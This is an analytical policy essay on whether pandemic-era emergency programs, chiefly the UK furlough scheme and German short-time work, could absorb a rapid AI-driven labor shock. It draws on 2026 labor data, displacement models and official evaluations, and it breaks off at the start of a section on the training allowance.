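# Could pandemic-era emergency economic programs absorb a fast AI labor shock?

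## How an AI labor shock would differ from the 2020 shutdown

In spring 2020, governments shut down large parts of their economies to slow the spread of COVID-19, then spent heavily to keep the affected workers and firms solvent. They paid employers to keep idle staff, subsidized payrolls, increased unemployment benefits and made emergency loans. They set up several of these programs within weeks.

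Pandemic-era emergency programs might also help in an *AI labor shock*. This would be a sharp fall, over months to about two years, in employers' demand for human work in particular occupations or sectors because AI does that work. No such shock has happened yet. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported in October that widespread AI-driven unemployment had not appeared, while Senate Democrats introduced a bill to enlarge unemployment benefits as a precaution. The question is whether programs that governments designed for a shutdown would help in an economy that is open and automating.

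### Four kinds of program, four tests

A *job retention scheme* pays part of wages so that employers keep staff they do not currently need. Under the UK's furlough scheme, those staff at first did no work. A *wage subsidy* gives employers public money toward their payroll whether or not anyone is idle. The US Paycheck Protection Program largely worked this way. *Unemployment insurance* pays temporary benefits to people who have lost a job. The US temporarily raised these payments and extended them to many workers it normally excludes. An *emergency credit facility* is a temporary program through which a central bank or government lends to firms or public bodies that markets will not fund, or guarantees loans to them.

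Job retention schemes and wage subsidies protect the *job match*, the tie between a worker and an employer, including the shared knowledge that would be lost if the tie broke. Unemployment insurance lets the tie break and protects the worker's income. Credit programs protect the employer, and help workers only if the employer keeps them.

Four tests apply to each program. Speed is the time between a government's decision and the arrival of the money. Targeting is how much of the money reaches the people and firms that the shock has hit. Poor targeting creates *deadweight*, which is public money spent on jobs or firms that would have survived without it. Cost is both the total bill and the bill per job or household helped. Exit is how the program ends and what then happens to the people it supported. In 2020, exit looked like the easiest test because people expected workplaces to reopen.

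### The bet on pausing and resuming

That expectation shaped much of the design of the pandemic programs. In *ESRI Roundtable*, a note for a Japanese government research institute, the labor economist Betsey Stevenson describes the early hope that the economy could pause and then resume exactly as before. Paying people to wait is good value if that hope is right. If a restaurant will reopen in June, firing its cooks in March only adds the expense of finding and training new ones.

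The early US figures seemed to support this. Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.7 percent in April, and payrolls fell by 20.5 million that month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020). The official April rate was probably an underestimate, because about 7.5 million more people than usual were recorded as employed but absent from work for "other reasons". White House economists calculated that counting them as unemployed would have raised the rate to 19.5 percent.

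Yet most of the unemployed expected their jobs back. Some 18.1 million described their layoff as temporary and only 2 million as permanent, according to Axios' *Unemployment rate soars to 14.7% in April* (2020). CEPR (2020), a Washington research group, calculated that temporary layoffs made up 78.3 percent of unemployment. The president's Council of Economic Advisers saw this as encouraging in its statement *April's Job Losses Show Many Workers Are Still Connected to Their Employers* (2020).

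Workers who expected to be recalled were not necessarily recalled, but unemployment did fall quickly. It has stayed below 5 percent since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The rate took seventeen months to fall from its peak to near normal, though it was still higher than in February 2020.

Part of the 2020 shock turned out to be lasting, even though its cause was obvious and nearly everyone believed it would pass. The pandemic went on longer than governments had expected, and Stevenson points out that consumers moved their spending from services to goods and some jobs became permanently more or less attractive. Some workers therefore needed to change industries, and for them, preserving the old job match was the wrong goal. Stevenson counts this as an argument for allowing layoffs and supporting people's incomes directly.

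### What AI would change

With AI there may be no reopening. Economists call the loss of a job that nobody expects to come back *displacement*. If an insurer hands its routine claims to an AI system, it will not want its claims handlers back in their old roles a year later, however good a match they were. Some of what they know about the firm and its customers may still be useful in another post there. But many of them will need *reallocation*, a move from shrinking employers and sectors to growing ones, and paying them to stay where they are hinders that move.

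The losses would also fall unevenly. In April 2020 unemployment rose sharply in every major group of workers, according to the Bureau's text, reprinted in The Pine Tree. The early signs with AI are much narrower. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, point to falling employment among young software developers and young customer service staff, while employment of older workers in both occupations has held steady or grown. This ought to make aid easier to target by occupation, but in 2020 governments often offered help by industry. Customer service staff work for banks, airlines and retailers, so aid by industry would miss many of them and pay for many people whose jobs were safe.

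Much emergency policy assumes that output and employment move together, as they do in an ordinary recession, when both fall. An AI labor shock could reduce employment without reducing output. A closed restaurant sold nothing in 2020, so lost revenue was a fair sign of need, but an insurer that automates its claims sells as much as before at lower cost. If governments again used lost revenue to decide which firms qualified for aid, they could exclude those cutting staff and pay the competitors losing business to them. In its economic policy framework, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) cites an extreme scenario from economists in which output doubles while wages collapse.

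The last difference, and perhaps the most awkward for the pandemic programs, is that many of the losses may never involve a layoff. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that in France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively looks much like that at other firms. A job retention scheme would help almost nobody in a hiring freeze of this sort, because it supports people who already have jobs. Ordinary unemployment insurance would do little better, since it pays people who have lost a job, not graduates who never got one.

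### The labor market in late 2026

US figures from the past few months fit slow hiring better than mass layoffs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force, which counts people who have work or are looking for it, shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one, but other economists were alarmed. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. AI's most visible effect on the month's numbers was positive, because investment in it helped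 manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement across the economy, but they did find that employment of young workers had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* uses records from the payroll company ADP, which serves roughly one in six American workers, and sorts occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. This gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers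 had no comparable gap.

The three economists do not claim to know how much of the 19 percent gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys give smaller estimates. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and when they control for remote work and exposure to interest-rate rises, and it kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. AI probably explains part of it.

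Announced layoffs rose in November but were down for the year to date. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, lists 75,321 planned job cuts for November, 71 percent more than in October and the most for any November since 2022. The total for the first eleven months, 692,510, was 41 percent lower than a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 percent, and for 142,393 since January, up 160 percent from a year earlier, according to the firm's figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The change in which industries are cutting jobs is perhaps more telling than the totals. Consumer goods makers announced the most cuts in November, and insurers announced the most the firm has ever recorded for them.

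CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, warns that these counts do not separate cuts due soon from more distant ones. Procter & Gamble's plan to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent, for example, runs to 2030. Employers also decide for themselves which cuts to attribute to AI, and a company may prefer to tell investors that the cause is automation rather than weak sales.

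### Temporary shock or lasting fall

A government facing numbers like these would have to decide whether the shock was temporary or lasting. Anthropic describes both cases. In a temporary shock, the labor market settles again after a disruption, and supports can end as it recovers. In an enduring restructuring, demand for human labor stays significantly lower, and the response has to be more permanent. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how governments respond, but the distinction holds regardless of its source.

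A government that mistakes a lasting shock for a temporary one spends years paying to preserve jobs that are gone, while the workers' other skills deteriorate. If it makes the opposite mistake, it lets good job matches break and sends people to retrain unnecessarily. Anthropic adds that some measures suited to a short shock could make a long one worse, because they tie income more closely to employment when that tie may need loosening. It identifies some of its own proposals as ones it would expect to phase out if the shock is long.

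The two cases are hard to tell apart at first because both begin with fewer vacancies, some layoffs, and young people who cannot find a first job. Several ordinary causes produce the same symptoms. When the Stanford findings first appeared, Google economists blamed interest rates, and other critics pointed to overhiring by technology firms and distortions left over from the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management was still asking in June 2026 where the AI jobs crisis was. The argument has lasted more than a year, even though it concerns some of the best payroll data available.

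Official indicators will not quickly settle whether jobs lost to an AI shock will return. Anthropic proposes the unemployment rate as the main signal for stepping up support, with about 5 percent as the baseline and about 10 percent as recession-level disruption. It also advises watching labor force participation and wages. The extra signals matter because the unemployment rate can fall when people stop looking for work, as it did in November. An AI shock would differ from the 2020 shutdown in what happens next, which no indicator can measure, however prompt. Whether demand for labor recovers depends on how far AI's abilities extend and on whether firms invent new work for people to do. In 2020, governments could at least watch infections and vaccinations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a project that tracks AI's effect on jobs, starts from the premise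 that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of its economic consequences.

A program for an AI shock would therefore have to begin before anyone knew which case it was meant for. That would make it much harder to end than the 2020 programs, because there would be no obvious date to stop.

### Why speed matters in itself

Even if the final number of lost jobs were known, the speed of the losses would still matter. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a model to isolate this effect, holding the eventual amount of automation fixed and changing only the pace.

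In the model, AI ends up doing 35 percent of all work, measured in worker-equivalents, and a tenth of that has already happened at the start. Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. The number of workers newly displaced at time $t$, as a share of the workforce, is

$$\Phi(t) = \bar{\imath}\,\kappa\,a(t)\,[1-a(t)]$$

where $\bar{\imath}$ is the 35 percent, $a(t)$ is the fraction of the adoption already complete, and $\kappa$ is the speed. The flow peaks at the halfway point, at $\bar{\imath}\kappa/4$. A higher $\kappa$ leaves the total unchanged, at 31.5 percent of the workforce, and squeezes it into fewer years. On the slow path ($\kappa = 0.30$) adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. On the fast path ($\kappa = 1$) it takes 4.4 years, and the peak is 8.75 percent.

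Displaced workers then join a queue for retraining and new jobs. The number who get through each year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho_0 U/Z}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number waiting, $Z$ is the most the system can handle in a year, and $\rho_0$ is the rate at which people finish when there is no crowding. With a short queue everyone moves at the rate $\rho_0$. With a long one, completions level off at $Z$ and each person waits longer. Levy Yeyati sets $\rho_0$ at 1.26 a year, which means an average wait of about nine and a half months. If the queue grew until the uncrowded rate would have produced three times as many completions as the system can manage, the formula gives a wait of about two and a half years.

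Workers occasionally get the chance to leave the labor force, for example through disability insurance or retirement, and they take it if it is worth more than staying in the queue. Crowding makes staying less attractive, and so do the lower wages that result when many retrained workers enter the same growing sectors together.

Levy Yeyati takes the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force from a 2024 US survey. After he standardizes for age, the share is 8.0 percent (18 percent among those aged 55 to 67). The completion rate comes from federal training records. He estimates how strongly people respond to the value of waiting from research on unemployment insurance after the 2008 recession, which found that ten extra weeks of benefits lowered the monthly chance of leaving the labor force by about half a percentage point, from 9.3 percent. He has no measurement of $Z$. In the main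 scenario he sets it equal to the peak flow on the slow path, 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, or over four million people in the US. The main federal training program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year. It is only one of many routes back to work, but the gap is a reason to doubt that real capacity is large.

Levy Yeyati tuned the model so that 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force for good on the slow path. In the tuned model, 26.0 percent leave on the fast path. With half the capacity, the shares rise to 24.4 percent on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast path.

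Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner, so he asks how large they must be to offset the damage. At full adoption, AI would have to raise labor productivity by a further 12.0 percent for the fast path to break even in market output. The threshold falls to 7.2 percent on a welfare measure that also counts the free time of people who stop working, which he values at 58 percent of earnings. Two scenarios based on OECD estimates put the gain at about 4 and 9 percent. The higher gain would justify the fast path on the welfare measure but not on market output.

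The exact percentages are unreliable because they depend heavily on the assumed amount of automation and on retraining capacity, which Levy Yeyati acknowledges is a guess. If AI takes over 25 percent of work instead of 35, the welfare threshold drops to 3.8 percent, and at 45 percent it rises to 9.9. The mechanism is more reliable because it requires only that the retraining system cannot expand as fast as the queue. Even the fast path is slower than an AI labor shock of two years or less. The nearest case he runs, at $\kappa = 2$, takes about 2.2 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Speeding up from 4.4 years to that pace requires a gain of 11.0 percent to break even in welfare and 17.5 percent in output.

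In the model, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs society the equivalent of 2.51 years of average earnings. About half of this, 1.29 years, falls on other people in the queue, who wait longer because of the extra worker. For a worker displaced five years after the peak, the total is 1.22 years. Delaying the automation of one job from the peak until then would therefore save society about 1.3 years of average earnings, before subtracting any productivity lost to the delay.

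This is a weaker case for furlough than it may seem, because the saving depends on the worker continuing to produce for those five years. A furloughed worker whose job AI has already taken is out of the queue but produces nothing, and five idle years cost far more than the delay saves. A furlough of a few months might be worthwhile if the worker retrained in that time or the employer found them a different post.

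## The UK furlough scheme, 2020 to 2021

The British government announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme on March 20, 2020, three days before the first national lockdown, and kept it open until September 30, 2021. Few governments relied more heavily on pausing jobs and resuming them later. HM Treasury and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), ran the scheme and later evaluated it. According to their report, *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023), it supported 11.7 million jobs at 1.3 million employers and cost about £70 billion.

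### How a claim worked

Only employers could apply. An employer chose the staff it had no work for, told them in writing that they were on furlough, and claimed a grant online. The grant covered 80 percent of each person's usual wages, up to £2,500 a month, plus the payroll tax and minimum pension contribution the employer owed. The employer had to pass the wage part on to the worker and could add to it. Among workers whose pay was regular enough to measure, about half still received their full wage in April 2020.

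HMRC was able to open claims on April 20, a month after the announcement, because it already had the information it needed. Under the Pay As You Earn system, British employers deduct income tax and social insurance from wages and report to HMRC each time they pay someone. HMRC accepted claims only for people who were on a payroll on March 19, the day before the announcement, so that employers couldn't invent employees after hearing about the money. This shut out some people who had just started a new job. HMRC gave itself 72 hours to check each claim and blocked more than 22,000 suspicious ones. The National Audit Office (2020), which audits public spending, reported that HMRC paid 99.5 percent of claims within six working days.

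At first a furloughed worker could do no work at all for the employer, though they could take a job elsewhere if their contract allowed it. From July 2020 employers could bring people back part-time and claim for the remaining hours. The government also began to shift the cost onto employers. HM Treasury and HMRC give the example of an employee on £28,000 a year, or £2,333 a month, who received £1,867 a month while on full furlough. Adding up their figures for wages, payroll tax and pension gives this monthly split:

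| Period | State pays | Employer pays |
|---|---|---|
| March to July 2020 | £2,064 | £0 |
| August 2020 | £1,867 | £197 |
| September 2020 | £1,633 | £430 |
| October 2020 | £1,400 | £664 |
| November 2020 to June 2021 | £1,867 | £197 |
| July 2021 | £1,633 | £430 |
| August and September 2021 | £1,400 | £664 |

The table shows two tapers because the government planned to close the scheme in October 2020, then extended it for eleven months when infections rose again. The government also restored the 80 percent grant and set a new payroll cut-off date of October 30. The number of jobs on furlough peaked at 8.9 million in May 2020, about 30 percent of all eligible jobs, and peaked again at 5 million in January 2021.

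### What £70 billion bought

UK unemployment peaked at 5.2 percent, although official forecasters still expected 12 percent in July 2020. Some of that gap came from an overly pessimistic forecast, so HM Treasury and HMRC used two other methods to estimate how many jobs the scheme saved.

For one estimate, the evaluators used the payroll cut-off dates to compare people who had started a new job in time to qualify with similar people who had started too late. In May 2020 the employment rate of the first group was 2.4 percentage points higher. Only 25 percent of that group were on furlough, as were 18 percent of the comparison group, so the evaluators scaled the gap up to estimate the effect on everyone who was furloughed. Adding a smaller effect from the second winter gave an estimate of 3.7 million jobs saved. For the other estimate, they asked employers how many more people they would have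 dismissed without the scheme, and whether they would have closed. That gave 4.4 million, with a margin of error from 3.9 to 4.8 million.

The headline figure of "around 4 million" is a compromise between the two estimates. New hires are often the first to lose their jobs in a downturn, so scaling up from them may exaggerate the effect on longer-serving staff. Employers who had taken the money also had some reason to say it mattered. On the other hand, the first method leaves out jobs at firms that would have collapsed. It is somewhat reassuring that two such different methods gave fairly similar results.

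Saving four million jobs for £70 billion works out at £17,500 each, slightly more than the £16,602 that the average furloughed job paid in a year. The four million estimate also implies that about two-thirds of the jobs on the scheme would probably have survived anyway. HM Treasury and HMRC do not count all the support for those jobs as deadweight, because many of the workers would have lost hours or pay, and their spending helped other firms. They count a payment as deadweight only if the employer would not have closed for good, would not have dismissed more people, and had no fall in turnover because of the pandemic. They also make a small adjustment for firms that had stopped trading for unrelated reasons. By this definition, deadweight was 4.7 percent of the jobs, or £3.3 billion. A looser test, which counts employers whose turnover did not fall, gives about £6.5 billion for the period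 to October 2020 alone. The 4.7 percent figure seems to overstate how well the scheme was targeted, since payments to a firm with a slight dip in sales and no plans to dismiss anyone do not count as deadweight.

Error and fraud cost about £3.5 billion, or 5.1 percent of spending, within a range of £2.0 to £5.4 billion. Most of it came from employers who claimed for people who were working. HMRC had earlier estimated these claims alone at £2.3 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022). In the auditors' 2020 survey of furloughed employees, 9 percent said they had worked at their employer's request. The abuse is hard to detect because workers may not know about the claim or may not want to report their employer. Part-time furlough reduced the problem by allowing employees to work some hours, but the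 added complexity led to other mistakes. By March 2023 HMRC had recovered about £775 million, and employers had voluntarily returned more than £1 billion.

Economists had worried most about what would happen when the scheme ended. It still covered 1.16 million jobs when it closed, and the Bank of England had discussed the risk of a rise in unemployment. Just before the deadline, Pope and Shearer argued in *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme* that the government should close it on time despite the jobs it still supported, and should limit any extension to sectors still under restrictions, such as aviation. The government closed it on time, and over the next three months unemployment fell by 79,000, while the number of people neither working nor looking for work rose by 90,000.

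By June 2022, 14.0 percent of people furloughed in the scheme's final month were no longer on any payroll, compared with 6.9 percent of employees who had never been furloughed. The difference is about 83,000 people. Of everyone ever furloughed, 54 percent were still in a job they had been furloughed from, 29 percent were on another payroll, and 17 percent were on none.

The exit went well, but the labor market was unusually strong when the payments stopped. In the last quarter of 2021 there were 4.1 vacancies for every 100 employees, compared with 2.7 in 2019. In hotels and restaurants, which had used furlough most heavily, the figure was 7.9, about double the normal level.

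HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that the scheme was worth £50 billion to society after costs, but this figure also depends on firms reopening. Following standard practice, they treat the grants as a transfer from taxpayers to workers and count only 20 pence in the pound as a real cost, for the economic damage done by raising the money. They also compare the scheme with doing nothing, rather than with an alternative such as higher unemployment benefits. Of the £67 billion in total benefits, £58 billion is extra output, nearly all of it in 2021 and 2022, because firms could reopen with their old staff and skip months of hiring. Without that output, the scheme would still have kept millions of households solvent, but by the same accounting its £17 billion of costs would have exceeded its benefits by about £8 billion. An AI labor shock might not end in a reopening that produces similar gains.

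### When a job match is worth keeping

*Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?* (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre, 2022) gives three reasons for paying to preserve the match between a worker and a job. Hiring and training are expensive for firms, and changing jobs is expensive for workers. Workers build up skills useful only in their current job. Losing a job often lowers a person's earnings for years afterwards.

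The three economists argue that firms may need a subsidy to keep even valuable matches, mainly because they lack cash. A firm in a slump may want to keep its staff but be unable to pay them, and negotiating temporary pay cuts with everyone is slow and awkward. Evidence from Italy after 2008 fits this, since firms short of cash used the Italian short-time work program much more, and each subsidized hour saved more jobs at those firms. The argument for furlough therefore applies most clearly to an employer who wants to keep a worker but cannot afford to.

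An invented example shows when keeping the match pays off for society as a whole. Let $M$ be the value of the match, meaning everything the worker and the firm would lose if it broke. Let $p$ be the chance that the job comes back, $T$ the number of months on furlough, and $y$ what the worker could produce each month elsewhere. Furlough is worthwhile if

$$p \times M > T \times y$$

The worker's pay does not appear because it is a transfer, as in the official evaluation.

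Suppose a hotel receptionist's match with their employer is worth £10,000 in April 2020. The hotel will almost certainly reopen, so the chance of the job returning, $p$, is 0.9. The lockdown leaves the receptionist no other work, so monthly output elsewhere, $y$, is zero. Furlough therefore protects an expected £9,000 and gives up no output. Now suppose an insurer has just automated a claims handler's job. The match is also worth £10,000, but $p$ is only 0.2 and the handler could produce £1,000 a month elsewhere. A year of furlough gives up £12,000 of output to protect an expected £2,000. Furlough breaks even at $pM/y$ months, where $M$ is the value of the match. For the claims handler, that is two months.

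Italy's experience shows what happens when $p$ turns out to be low. Giupponi and colleagues compared workers' incomes, including benefits, before and after a spell of short-time work in the years after 2008. In Germany, where the slump was short, incomes had fully recovered after three years. Italy's slump lasted longer. After three years, incomes there were still 30 percent below their old level and approaching those of people who had lost their jobs, so the program had mostly delayed the loss.

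Paying firms to keep workers can also leave growing firms short of staff. In Italy, firms that were less productive than average before the recession were twice as likely to use the program, and productive firms grew more slowly in areas where more low-productivity firms had access to it. The effect was small, but the program was also small compared with 2020. In the UK, productive firms added staff faster than unproductive ones whether or not they used furlough, but by September 2021 the gap was 4.4 percentage points among furlough users and 8.2 among firms that never used it. HM Treasury and HMRC conclude that furlough may have slightly slowed the movement of workers to more productive firms.

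The calculation changes if AI cuts hiring in so many occupations at once that the claims handler has almost no chance of finding other work. Then $y$ is close to zero, and a year of furlough loses little output. But $p$ is low too, so furlough protects little and is mainly income support paid through an employer.

Furlough is generous income support for the people who get it. The worker on £28,000 received £1,867 a month, while payments of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, averaged about £620 in the official estimates. But only people who still have an employer can get furlough, and the employer decides whether they do. If the aim is to replace lost income when jobs are scarce, it is hard to see why two claims handlers with the same rent should get such different sums because one firm used the scheme and the other made its worker redundant.

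A shortage of vacancies weakens the common objection that generous support stops people looking for work. Job seekers are then mostly competing with one another for the same jobs, so when one person searches less, others have a better chance of finding one. Giupponi and colleagues found signs of this in several countries, and the effect seems stronger for unemployment insurance than for short-time work.

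### Employers who automate

The insurer in the example does not fit the economic case for furlough, because it has the cash to pay its claims handlers and has decided it no longer needs them. A subsidy might still lead it to keep the handlers on its books for as long as the state pays, putting off both the redundancy costs and the bad publicity.

Under the British rules, employers could furlough people "regardless of whether they expected to later make the employee redundant," according to HM Treasury and HMRC. Employers using the furlough scheme made about 776,000 people redundant because of the pandemic while the scheme was running. Other countries have attached conditions to short-time work, such as a ban on dismissals or a recovery plan. Giupponi and colleagues see the power to ban dismissals as one of the main advantages of short-time work over temporary layoffs on unemployment benefit.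 But a ban would suit an AI shock badly, because an employer that had automated the work would either stay out of the scheme or keep people in jobs that no longer existed.

The official deadweight test would not detect the problem either. The insurer would have dismissed its claims handlers without the money, so evaluators would record their jobs as protected. This hardly mattered for 2020. HM Treasury and HMRC considered whether the scheme had propped up jobs with no future, and concluded from later employment records that it had not done so on a significant scale. In an AI shock, such jobs could account for most of the spending, and a government would need a different test, such as whether the worker was back at work for the same employer a year later.

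Making employers pay a share is the most promising safeguard. Employers have a reason to contribute for workers they expect to need again, and will usually let the others go. The British tapers suggest that this works. HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that each extra percentage point of wages that employers had to pay cut the number of jobs on furlough by 3 percent. They are cautious about the model behind this estimate, which cannot show whether the people who left furlough went back to work. Redundancies peaked in October 2020, just as employers' contributions went up, though firms may have decided on many of them earlier.

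Employer contributions would be a weaker filter for jobs likely to return in an AI shock than in a pandemic. In 2020 the firms under most pressure were closed by law and expected to reopen. In an AI shock, an insurer that had automated its work could easily afford £664 a month for each idle worker, while a smaller rival losing customers to it could not, even if the rival had a better chance of recovering and taking people back. Contributions would also need to start early. The first British version charged employers nothing for five months, which is a long time to let firms keep idle staff on the scheme for free.

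A government could try to limit the scheme to affected work instead. British officials considered targeting the worst-hit sectors but gave up because they had poor data on turnover and sectors were hard to define. Targeting job losses from AI would be harder, since officials would have to know what each person did and whether AI now did it. The scheme was also little tested on the kind of office work that AI now threatens. In April and May 2020, furlough covered 84 percent of jobs in hotels and restaurants but only 6 percent in finance and insurance.

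### People who are never hired

The payroll cut-off date that made furlough quick and fairly safe also excludes anyone who has not yet found a first job. This is probably the scheme's biggest gap for an AI shock, since AI's clearest early effect is on the hiring of young people. Even among people with jobs, Giupponi and colleagues found in German survey data from 2020 that short-time work mostly protected established, higher-income workers, while the young and the less educated relied more on unemployment insurance.

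*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), a simulation published in October, separates losses through dismissal from losses through hiring. The model has 300 people and 25 firms. AI applicants cost 70 percent of a human wage and apply to five firms in each period, while a person gets about one chance. A firm dismisses a worker if a good enough AI applicant is available and the wages saved over twelve periods would exceed the cost of firing. Fofanah ran the model 30 times with AI and 30 times without.

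In Fofanah's model, AI left 12.2 fewer people in work on average. Fofanah then made firing so expensive that no firm would ever do it, which amounts to a ban on dismissals. AI still left 5.0 fewer people in work (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 6.1), because it filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. So even a furlough scheme that prevented every dismissal would leave about two-fifths of the model's job losses. When Fofanah made customers less responsive to lower prices, so that firms had less reason to expand, losses from reduced hiring rose to 13.0 and became the larger part of the total.

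Raising the price of AI to match the cost of a person stopped dismissals without any ban, but 27.7 fewer people had jobs. Cheap AI had encouraged firms to expand, and some of the new positions went to people. Expensive AI gave firms less reason to grow, and it still filled many of the vacancies because it applied more often.

These results are not forecasts, because Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration, wages in the model never change, and the supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited. Even without AI, the model has only about 250 positions for 300 people, a far worse labor market than Britain's. But the mechanism is simple, and it fits the French and US hiring data.

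### Furlough as a way to buy time

The best argument for using furlough anyway is that nobody will know at first which jobs are coming back. Dismissals are hard to reverse, and a few months of furlough lets employers delay that decision while they find out what the technology can do. If officials guess that half of the jobs will return ($p$ = 0.5), and the match is still worth £10,000 and other work £1,000 a month, the break-even length is five months. That is long enough for some firms to discover that they cut back too far, and for others to move people into new roles.

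A short furlough may cost even less than this suggests, because people who lose their jobs rarely find another immediately. In British survey data, an unemployed person has typically had only about a 28 percent chance of being in work three months later. If a new job would produce £2,000 a month and people find work at a steady pace, the average unemployed worker would produce only about £280 a month over those three months. Three months of furlough would then cost about £840 in lost output, which is less than the value of the match even if the chance of recall were one in ten.

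That result depends on the worker looking for another job while on furlough. If they wait for a recall that never comes, the search starts three months late and the loss is £6,000. The British rules allowed second jobs, and 1.2 million people held one at some point while on furlough, but 61 percent of them already had it before the scheme began. Some employees whom researchers interviewed did not know they could take other work, or were sure they could not. A version for AI would need to tell people plainly to look for other work, and perhaps require it after the first month or two.

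Part-time furlough could suit an AI labor shock better than the original all-or-nothing scheme, because AI often takes over some of a person's tasks before it takes over the job. A claims team might work three days a week on the difficult cases while the firm decides how many people it needs. Levy Yeyati's queue of displaced workers is another reason to stagger departures, but only if people leave furlough better prepared for other work.

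The scheme's weak point is its end date. The British government extended it by eleven months even with infection figures to guide the decision, and in an AI shock many people would still be on the scheme at every deadline. In 2021 a surge in vacancies made it easy to keep to the final end date. A government that cannot count on such a surge should probably write the time limit into law at the start, along with monthly increases in employers' contributions.

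Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue against regulation to halt automation. They want the government to plan for rapid job losses and to have the infrastructure to expand assistance quickly, which they call a potentially "low-risk, high-reward option." They do not propose a new furlough scheme, but the part of the old one that worked best, the payroll link that let HMRC check claims and pay them within days, is infrastructure of this kind. HMRC's records also show when somebody's wages stop, so in principle the same link could support quick payments to people who have already lost their jobs.

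## Short-time work for permanent change in Germany and Spain

The British furlough scheme had no specific support for workers whose jobs had disappeared. Germany and Spain do have programs for such workers, and both grew out of *short-time work*, in which an employer cuts hours, sometimes to zero, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Ordinary short-time work is meant for temporary cuts, but the German and Spanish variants cover cuts that may be permanent and aim to use the subsidized time to prepare people for other work.

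### Ordinary Kurzarbeit

A firm can use Kurzarbeit, Germany's standard short-time work scheme, when a temporary and unavoidable loss of work cuts pay by more than a tenth for at least a third of its staff. The employer pays for the hours people still work. The unemployment insurance fund, which employers and workers finance through contributions, replaces 60 percent of the net pay workers lose, or 67 percent if they have children. The employer still owes social insurance contributions on most of the lost pay. The normal limit is twelve months, though governments have repeatedly raised it to 24 by decree.

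In 2020 the German government only had to loosen these rules. It let firms apply when a tenth of their staff lost hours, refunded the social contributions and raised the replacement rate for people who stayed on short-time work for long periods. About six million people were on Kurzarbeit in April 2020, close to a fifth of all employees.

For an AI labor shock, the condition that matters is that the loss of work must be temporary. An insurer that has permanently automated its claims department does not qualify, but one that says it is waiting to see how the technology develops might, and the employment agency would have trouble proving it wrong. Germany encourages firms to train staff during Kurzarbeit by refunding part of the social contributions when staff take courses. A 2023 law extended that refund, according to the employers' federation BDA's *FAQ Weiterbildungsförderung Beschäftigter*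 (2024).

### Moving workers into a transfer company

Germany's older short-time work program for permanent job losses is Transferkurzarbeitergeld, the transfer short-time allowance. When an employer plans to cut jobs, for example by closing a plant, it negotiates the terms with its works council, the elected body that represents the staff. Workers facing dismissal can then sign a contract that ends their old job and gives them a temporary one with a *transfer company*, usually a specialist firm. The transfer company helps them apply for jobs and arranges training, but has no production work for them. They can leave as soon as they find a new job.

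To qualify, the workers must be at risk of unemployment because of a restructuring, and the loss of work must be permanent. The employer must also consult the employment agency and have the workers' skills assessed before they move. The unemployment insurance fund pays the allowance, which replaces the same 60 or 67 percent of lost net pay as Kurzarbeit, for at most twelve months. The old employer pays the social contributions, holiday pay and the transfer company's fees, often tops up the allowance, and usually shares the cost of training. It covers part of this with the wages it saves when workers give up their notice periods to move early.

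Under this program, the state pays for a person's time between jobs without trying to keep them in their old job. The program has stayed small compared with the size Kurzarbeit reaches in a recession, partly because it requires a negotiated restructuring and an employer that can pay its share.

The best evidence on whether transfer companies work comes from *Safety Net or Helping Hand?*, a study by the Halle Institute for Economic Research. People who entered transfer companies did worse afterwards than displaced workers who did not, but this comparison is biased against the program because workers with good prospects elsewhere tend to turn the offer down. The economists therefore compared workers by whether their employer had offered a transfer company. By that measure, access to one raised the chance of having a job five years later but had no clear effect on earnings. Employers that set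 up transfer companies may also differ from others in other ways, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### The training allowance

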